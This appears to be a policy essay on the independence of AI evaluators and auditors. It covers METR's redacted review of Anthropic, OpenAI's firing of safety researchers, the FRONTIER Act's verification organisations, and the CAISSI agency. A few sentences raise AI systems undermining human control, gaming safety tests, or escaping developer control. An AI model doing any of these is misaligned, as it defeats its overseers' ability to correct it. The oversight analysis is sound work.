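The result is uncertain, and readers can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR explains in the opening statement of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether any findings depended heavily on them, and it could share its broadest conclusions freely. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and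 could not discuss, and added that some cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to keep its confidential information from speeding up its rivals' work. This is a respectable safety argument, especially from a company that had just called for the whole industry to slow down, but a company that cared only about staying ahead of its competitors would want the same thing. A reader who cannot see the redacted material cannot tell which motive mattered more. Edwards, the law professor who warned about cultural capture, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

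METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss worse because another expert might have read it differently. Cotra (2026), writing in her own name and not for METR, had made the general argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that the science of predicting whether people will lose control of AI is so young that an auditor has few clear claims to verify. There are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned to do well on existing tests. A trusted evaluator's verdict is therefore a poor substitute for evidence that many people can argue over.

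The access did let METR catch something that outsiders could not have. Anthropic had published a risk report in August, and METR had read both the public version and a longer private one. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but admitted that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

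The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a large enough speed-up as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

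METR had been blunter in May, when it reviewed the February edition of the same report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

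This history is evidence against the idea that METR softens its findings to stay in favour, at least with Anthropic. It doesn't rule the idea out, because outsiders can't see criticisms that METR chose not to make. Anthropic's control over redactions changed what the public could read, but there is no sign that it changed METR's conclusions.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Between these two reports, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the August investigation. The company dismissed two others with him: Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the three published a four-page letter a week later.

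OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on confidential information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* quotes a company statement that it dismissed them "after a thorough investigation". The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and it has not said publicly what any of the three did. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

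Korbak gives a different reason. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, the three deny any foul play in their dealings with METR and deny being the source of a September article in The Information about whether OpenAI could still monitor its newest model, Astra.

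Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department never did. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

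The two sides' accounts of Korbak's case may conflict less than they seem to. If he told METR something that OpenAI regarded as confidential, OpenAI could call it mishandling information, while he could honestly call it doing his job. Whether OpenAI was right would depend on what he said and what his instructions were, and neither side has made that public. Someone whose job is to explain a company's secrets to an outside evaluator constantly has to judge what he may share, and if the rules are vague, the company can nearly always find a violation afterwards.

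The dismissals came after METR published its August report, so any effect would be on the next investigation. Employees who see METR's contact escorted from the building may decide to answer the next evaluator's questions as briefly as possible, even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss him. Wang thought this was the message to her former colleagues. There is no evidence yet of how they have reacted.

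In the letter, the three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR would examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), setting its own priorities within the agreed access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

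The terms Apollo disclosed are more detailed than those in most such arrangements. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction protects readers from rumours, but it also means that a worried employee cannot get a warning published just by telling an evaluator.

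### Marriages, job moves and shared funders

Friendships and family ties could influence METR even without these contracts. In a September report for Axios, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) found that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too closely tied to the leading companies. Critics also pointed to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

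Curi gives two examples. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The second point is a good answer to the suggestion that the investigator's husband sat on the board while she or her colleagues examined the company, but it does not address METR's later work at OpenAI. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Keeping employees out of assessments of a spouse's organisation would be a straightforward way to apply that policy.

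*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) goes much further and concludes that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that, under the independence rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the task. Its website lists about 25 technical employees for the whole industry.

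The usual defence is that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judge what frontier models can do. This is a strong argument for recruiting evaluators from within the field. METR's website now lists Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the August team, among its own technical staff, and it would be hard to assemble a team with the same knowledge from people who had never met anyone at OpenAI. But a shortage of experts does not justify evaluators sharing an office with company staff or assessing a close relative's organisation. Rules could prevent both with little loss of expertise.

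Outsiders with fewer friends in the industry have drawbacks too. Curi reports that the contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI complains that many existing evaluations look only at performance and neglect, for example, how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Such a contractor may have no social ties to Anthropic, but it would normally expect payment.

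The non-profits also get their money from a small circle of funders. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that one organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), directs 30% to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding. The estimate is rough at best, since the article gives the same total of $336 million for AI safety grants since 2017 and for grants to all causes since 2011. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. The article reports no evidence that his job there has influenced any grant.

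METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR has since moved away from this source and now has more varied donors. Without that variety, an organisation's income can collapse. Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and it had to live off its savings. Outsiders don't know whether a donor deliberately withdrew or a grant simply ended, but an organisation with such unstable income has reason to worry about upsetting a major funder.

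METR still has one tie to the industry. It lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to it, among the supporters it thanks. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the fund is backed by Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. METR's ban, as worded on its website, covers frontier companies and their employees but does not mention their investors.

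### What the funding rule changes

Under METR's rule, developers never pay it, so they cannot threaten to stop paying, which is the threat that kept Gujarat's auditors compliant. The rule also stops a company's staff from buying goodwill with personal donations. The remaining financial influence is indirect, through investors' philanthropy and free use of models, and METR has enough other money to survive losing either.

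Developers keep the other means of control. OpenAI set the dates of the August investigation and chose METR to do it, though it could have chosen a more agreeable evaluator. Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. Both companies employ the people whom METR needs to interview, and both can outbid METR for its own researchers. METR's right to disclose that a company has made redactions weakens the company's power to block publication, since a company that cuts heavily can expect METR to say so publicly. But METR can only disclose the removal of something it has seen, so this right doesn't help when a company refuses access.

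More donations would not solve this. Henry Papadatos, who runs the evaluation group SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but depended only on their goodwill. One of the LessWrong critics wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and legislation to compel companies after sufficiently serious incidents. An evaluator with such legal backing could publish a damning report without risking its future access.

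## Auditors hired by AI developers: the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

METR examined OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies allowed it to. Two American initiatives from 2026 would make outside checks routine. Six companies promised to hire auditors in an accord with the White House, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to do so. Under both, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

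### The accord and its deadlines

The White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. They promised to monitor the risks of their models, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the company's response. The commitments are voluntary, and the accord gave no dates.

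The deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

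Oddly, these companies will hire their auditors a month before their own standards for safety controls are due, so they could settle the fee and the scope before anyone knows how much there is to check. As Stan points out, audits also have no completion deadline, so a company could meet every deadline with a signed contract and no findings.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. It could also accept a narrow scope that excludes the worst risks, and customers might take the result as an endorsement of the whole system. It is also unclear whether an evaluator such as METR, which takes no payment from developers, would count as an auditor hired by a company.

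Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm that would probably gain, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. This fits Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation that benefits them.

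The complaint may still be right, since cheap audits were one of the problems in Gujarat. The proposed ban on firms auditing controls they designed would hurt established firms at least as much as new ones. The proposed demand for formal accreditation deserves more suspicion, because it would favour firms that already have it over small technical evaluators that may understand the models better. Desai wants accreditation only "where appropriate", and she warns against making audits too expensive for smaller developers, which one might not expect from an audit firm.

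### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill kept the main provisions on frontier AI from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the draft became a bill in only seven weeks.

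The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains two separate outside checks. One is a yearly audit of "large" developers, which must each publish a safety framework and hire a third party to check whether they follow it. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

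The developer and this auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. These bans would stop an auditor from holding shares in its client or earning a bonus for a clean report. They would probably not remove the more ordinary pressure to keep a client, because the bill does not define "financial interest" and expressly lets the developer pay for the auditor's services. An auditor that earned half its income from one developer could obey both rules and still worry about next year's contract. The bill also doesn't limit how often a developer may change auditors.

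Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years count as "very large" and must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The compliance auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

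Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That risk covers incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The IVO would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. There is no agreed way to do this, so it would be hard to tell whether an IVO was being lenient or was just optimistic.

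Strangely, the bill does not repeat for IVOs its bans on financial interests and on pay that depends on results. Instead, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to issue rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest. The rules must require IVOs to disclose their sources of funding, and every IVO report must include a signed statement that the IVO has no conflict as the rules define it. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a notice-and-comment process, in which an agency publishes draft rules and anyone may respond. AI companies would have both the motive and the staff to respond at length. Copying the two bans into the section on IVOs would at least keep companies from using that process to weaken them.

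### Access, redaction and publication

The FRONTIER Act would give auditors much of the access that METR has had to negotiate. A very large developer must give its IVO prompt access to the unredacted records, systems and staff that the IVO reasonably needs. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and business information. The IVO's report must describe any material limit on what it could examine. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. Compliance auditors get similar access, though the developer may make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes and copies.

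The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot remove anything before the government reads it. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will fix the faults, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the plan is adequate. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model.

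The public sees only a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets, personal information, and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the cuts. An unfavourable finding is not in itself a reason for a cut. But the developer may also remove details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which the IVO examines, so a finding that a safeguard does not work could easily be removed too.

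Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can challenge a cut they think is too broad, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to rule on it. The Under Secretary thus acts as the neutral referee that METR lacked at Anthropic. However, neither the IVO nor a member of the public can start such a review, and the reports are exempt from freedom of information law. The public would therefore depend on officials to notice that something was missing and challenge the cut.

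The rules for compliance audits are weaker and somewhat muddled. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which forwards a redacted copy to the government. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to the redacted version on request, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it has redacted, and if that clause governs, the first is pointless.

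### Licences, lawsuits and rechecks

To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan covering its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry. The IVO can lose the licence if it departs from the plan, loses its independence or falls behind the technology.

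An IVO must also lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to fall short of the standard, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is a clever provision because it gives IVOs a reason to report faults even when doing so loses them business. It might also lead them to list every conceivable fault in their reports, so that no later failure could count against them.

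The bill removes most of the other reasons for an IVO to be careful. A licensed IVO is immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that carelessly passed a model that later did $2 billion of damage to property would owe the owners nothing. The section on IVOs sets fines for developers but none for IVOs. Some protection is arguably justified, since few firms would take the work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them, but the bill also protects careless work.

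The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an IVO's findings. This resembles the rechecks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't set a minimum number of rechecks, require random selection, or specify who would pay.

None of this would start soon. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers get up to a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the Under Secretary issued the rules and the first suitable licence on the last day allowed for the rules, these developers would have until 30 June 2028.

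A system like this needs a capable office to run it, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the Act for doing little to establish one. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, the earlier draft gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, a part in the IVO scheme and authorised $100 million a year for it. The Foundation thinks Congress should fund the center's technical work heavily but leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

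### Supporters, opponents and the revised bill

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the parts of the bill that require independent audits. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind.

Keeping out rivals, the motive Stigler's theory would suggest, is a poor explanation for OpenAI's support because the heaviest duties fall only on companies of its size. If OpenAI had a selfish motive, it was more likely the effect on state law. The July bill would have overridden frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois and stopped states from passing new ones on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A developer might well prefer one federal audit by a firm of its choice to several stricter state regimes. Nothing in Lehane's statement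 shows that this was OpenAI's motive.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the override, which had no expiry date. It also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and let developers decide whether to release a model.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, as of early December, the bill no longer overrode stronger state laws, which is the clearest change, but still relied on IVOs and set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, had not formally joined the new version, though the two were still talking. Hashim and colleagues do not report any change to who chooses or pays the IVO.

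They prefer a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers could not dismiss those evaluators, but the government's leaders could.

### Connecticut, Illinois and California

State legislators have tried three different ways to bring in private auditors. They differ mainly in what the developer gets in return.

Connecticut has gone furthest with IVOs. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, describes a multi-year pilot under a law the state enacted in spring 2026. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A company certified by one of them would have an easier time in court but could still lose.

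California's SB 813 would have offered developers more by letting them earn protection from tort liability, meaning liability to pay people they had harmed. To qualify, a developer would have had to meet the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill, which the non-profit Fathom had backed, failed in the 2026 session. AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return.

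DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compared the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois in June. Only Illinois's SB 315, which was not yet law, required third-party audits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden that requirement, but the revised version leaves it in place if it is stronger than the federal rule.

The Illinois approach has an advantage for anyone worried about capture. A developer facing a compulsory audit wants to get through it cheaply and without embarrassment, but if a certificate also protects the developer in court, an easy one is worth a great deal of money, and the temptation to shop around for it grows with the danger. Connecticut's partial protection creates less of this temptation than California's shield would have. The Connecticut limit of five IVOs should make them easier to supervise, but it also makes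 each one harder to replace.

### Regulatory markets

The theory behind IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who calls her proposal "regulatory markets". Under this proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, without prescribing how to reach them. It then licenses private regulators that have shown they can achieve those outcomes. Finally, it requires companies to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for the business. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has proposed a version that he calls private governance, and Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

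Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and that rules written today will soon be obsolete. They say a private regulator can hire specialists and change its tests within weeks, and if it is slow or incompetent, a better one can take its clients. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, praised the FRONTIER Act on these grounds in a statement published by Capitol Releases, calling for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

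Competition rewards whatever the customer wants. Someone who buys bad shoes soon finds out and buys elsewhere. A developer that buys a careless safety assessment may be happy with it because it was quick and its findings were mild, while the people in danger had no part in the purchase. Developers surely want some things that the public also wants, such as expertise and speed. They may even want a strict verifier if their customers and investors would distrust a lenient one, but competition for clients did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

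Hadfield's scheme addresses this through licensing. Verifiers compete for developers' business but keep their licences only while they satisfy the government, so competition should make them cheaper and more inventive without making them lax. This argument depends on the government being able to recognise a lax verifier before a disaster happens. Catastrophes are rare, so a bad verifier might have a clean record for years. To identify one sooner, officials would need much of the expertise they were using private verifiers to supply.

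Only a handful of developers could meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for an IVO. If there were five, an IVO that upset one would lose a fifth of its potential clients. If there were only two or three IVOs, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence, since the remaining firms might not have enough staff to take over the work. The bill's sponsors seem to have seen the problem, because the bill would require Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, and any threats to their independence.

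### A lost client against a possible claim

Much depends on who pays when something goes wrong. In a hypothetical case, an IVO earns $2 million a year from a developer and finds a serious fault in the developer's safeguards. The fault has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that leads to a $500 million claim. If the IVO reports the fault, the developer will hire another firm.

Reporting the fault therefore costs the IVO $2 million a year. If it keeps quiet, the FRONTIER Act makes it immune from the claim unless its conduct falls within the narrow exception, but it could still lose its licence. Suppose the licence is worth $20 million in future business, and the government discovers the fault only if there is a disaster. The expected cost of silence is then 1% of $20 million, or $200,000, a tenth of the annual cost of reporting the fault.

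Rechecks would change this by making discovery more likely. An IVO can expect to lose money by staying silent once the chance of discovery exceeds 10%, because a 10% chance of losing $20 million cancels out the $2 million that the client is worth. If officials had a second IVO repeat one in five assessments, and the second IVO always found the fault, the expected cost of silence would be at least $4 million.

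Now suppose an insurer must pay claims against the developer and also makes $2 million a year from this client before claims. For the insurer, the fault has an expected cost of 1% × $500 million = $5 million a year. Ignoring it to please the client would turn a $2 million gain into an expected loss of $3 million. The insurer does better to demand a repair, raise the premium by at least $5 million, or drop the client. The developer would rather make any repair that costs less than the premium increase.

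The insurer loses its incentive to be honest if it would pay only a small part of the claim. If the policy covers at most $100 million, the expected cost falls to $1 million, which is less than the value of keeping the client. The same is true if the policy covers the full $500 million but the insurer has only $100 million to pay with. In this example, the policy limit and the insurer's capital must both exceed $200 million for the insurer to be better off being honest.

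The insurer must also estimate the danger realistically. If it puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, the fault seems to cost only $500,000 a year. It will act against its client's wishes only if it puts the chance above 0.4%.

A legal shield such as the one in SB 813 has the opposite effect. If a certificate protected a developer with this fault from the whole $500 million claim, it would be worth $5 million a year to the developer. The victims, who would have had no say in choosing the certifier, would bear that cost.

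### Clearinghouse, insurance and assurance levels

Three proposals are meant to repair the arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would have a federal body assign auditors to developers. AI Frontiers would require developers to carry liability insurance. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, proposes four levels of assurance, which Brundage and colleagues set out in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

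| Scheme | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who bears a loss if the checker misses a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Victims and the developer |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer, from among licensed IVOs | The developer | Victims and the developer; the IVO may lose its licence |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through a fee | Victims and the developer; the auditor may lose its accreditation |
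| Mandatory insurance | The developer, from among insurers | The developer, through its premium | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer and victims |
| AVERI's assurance levels | The levels do not settle this | The levels do not settle this | The levels do not settle this |

The clearinghouse is closest to the Gujarat experiment. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry, use the money to help new audit firms enter the market, and decide which firm audits which developer. Assigning auditors this way would remove the $2 million penalty for honesty in the example above.

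The fee is the weak point. Membership would be voluntary, so developers with the most to hide could stay out, and a developer that disliked its auditor could threaten to leave. The government could help considerably by making membership compulsory or by requiring it of developers that sell to federal agencies.

The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the work because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan pressure. But its proposal would have a federal body accredit and assign those auditors, so a president who wanted to protect a friendly company would need to sway only that body. Random assignment by published software, as in Gujarat, would leave officials less room for favours, although they would still control the list of accredited auditors.

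AI Frontiers proposes insurance, under which the developer still chooses and pays the organisation that assesses the risk, but that organisation has its own capital at stake. The advantage is that this works even if nobody supervises the assessor closely, because an insurer that underestimates the danger will eventually lose money.

But "eventually" may be a long time. Insurers price car accidents well because there are millions of them, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. When several insurers are guessing, the developer will tend to choose the cheapest, which is often the one that has most underestimated the risk. A large disaster could also exceed the capital of every insurer involved, and premiums don't reflect losses that nobody can pay. One flaw might cause claims against several developers at once. Lawmakers could respond with high minimum cover, strict capital requirements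 and a shared fund for the largest losses, but somebody would then have to regulate the insurers, who would have strong reasons to lobby that regulator.

Insurance also does little to make developers more open about faults. An insurer wants its client to repair a fault but has good reason to keep it from the public, because a published finding could help victims win lawsuits against the client. The insurer cares only about harm for which its client would be legally liable. If the law is unclear about who is liable when an AI system acts without instructions, the premium will reflect only part of the danger. Mandatory insurance would therefore work better alongside published audits than as a replacement for them.

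AVERI's levels instead rate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would be easy to add to the White House accord. Under its present terms, a company could keep its promise to hire an auditor with either a two-week document review or a six-month investigation. If each company had to state its audit's level, readers could at least tell the two apart.

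The levels do less to address the auditor's motives, since an auditor with full access may still fear losing its client. AVERI's American policy director praised the FRONTIER Act's auditing provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases, and the levels would work well enough with the bill, which leaves minimum requirements for assessments to the Under Secretary. For example, a rule that very large developers must reach the second level would stop them from choosing an IVO because it asked for less access, though they could still choose one because it was agreeable.

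## A government evaluator under political direction: CAISSI

A government evaluator can upset the officials who direct it, although it loses no fees when it upsets a developer. The main American example is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models, sometimes before their release. The department would also license IVOs under the FRONTIER Act. CAISSI has had three names since 2023, and press reports from autumn 2026 describe the White House as directly involved in running it.

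### Three names and two mandates

The unit began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration set up the institute in November 2023 to carry out the department's share of a new executive order on AI, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* gave it three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting the institutions working on it.

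The institute had political ties from the start. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House National Economic Council, and in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* she described herself as one of the driving forces behind the executive order.

In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre stayed inside NIST but became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Its listed tasks, which do not include the word "safety", were to sign voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations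 of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

By October 2026 the centre had become CAISSI, in which "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The mandate hardly changed this time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

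An elected government is entitled to change an agency's priorities, and this one did so openly, so the new mandate is weak evidence of capture. The centre's role as a contact point is more worrying. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* observes that the centre describes itself this way and does not call itself an independent evaluator. An office that looks after companies' relations with the government will find it awkward to criticise their products.

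CAISI also cannot make a developer cooperate. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. The two older agreements had been open to renegotiation, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the new terms reflect Lutnick's directives and the president's AI action plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). The voluntary agreements have given it real access, but any of the five companies could withdraw.

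### A year without a settled director

In April 2026, a new director of the centre lost the job within days of getting it, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

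Meanwhile, the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what the leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026) relayed this claim in June, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, from a news story that cited several people familiar with the matter. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

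The Associated Press goes too far when it says the centre has stopped publishing its research. NIST still issues guidance under the CAISSI name, including a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on how to measure the "uplift" that AI gives its users. The centre's own page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after news of the halt.

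The missing reports therefore seem to be mainly on leading American models. This could be for sound security reasons. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, whereas American developers show the centre unreleased models in confidence, and detailed reports on their capabilities might help an attacker. But a government that simply wanted to promote American AI would make the same choice, and officials have not explained their decision.

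### The reports about the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) passed on a story from The Information on 12 October. According to a White House official, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. The White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

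The Associated Press relied on different sources for its November report, two former government officials who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics told the news agency that the White House might politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money.

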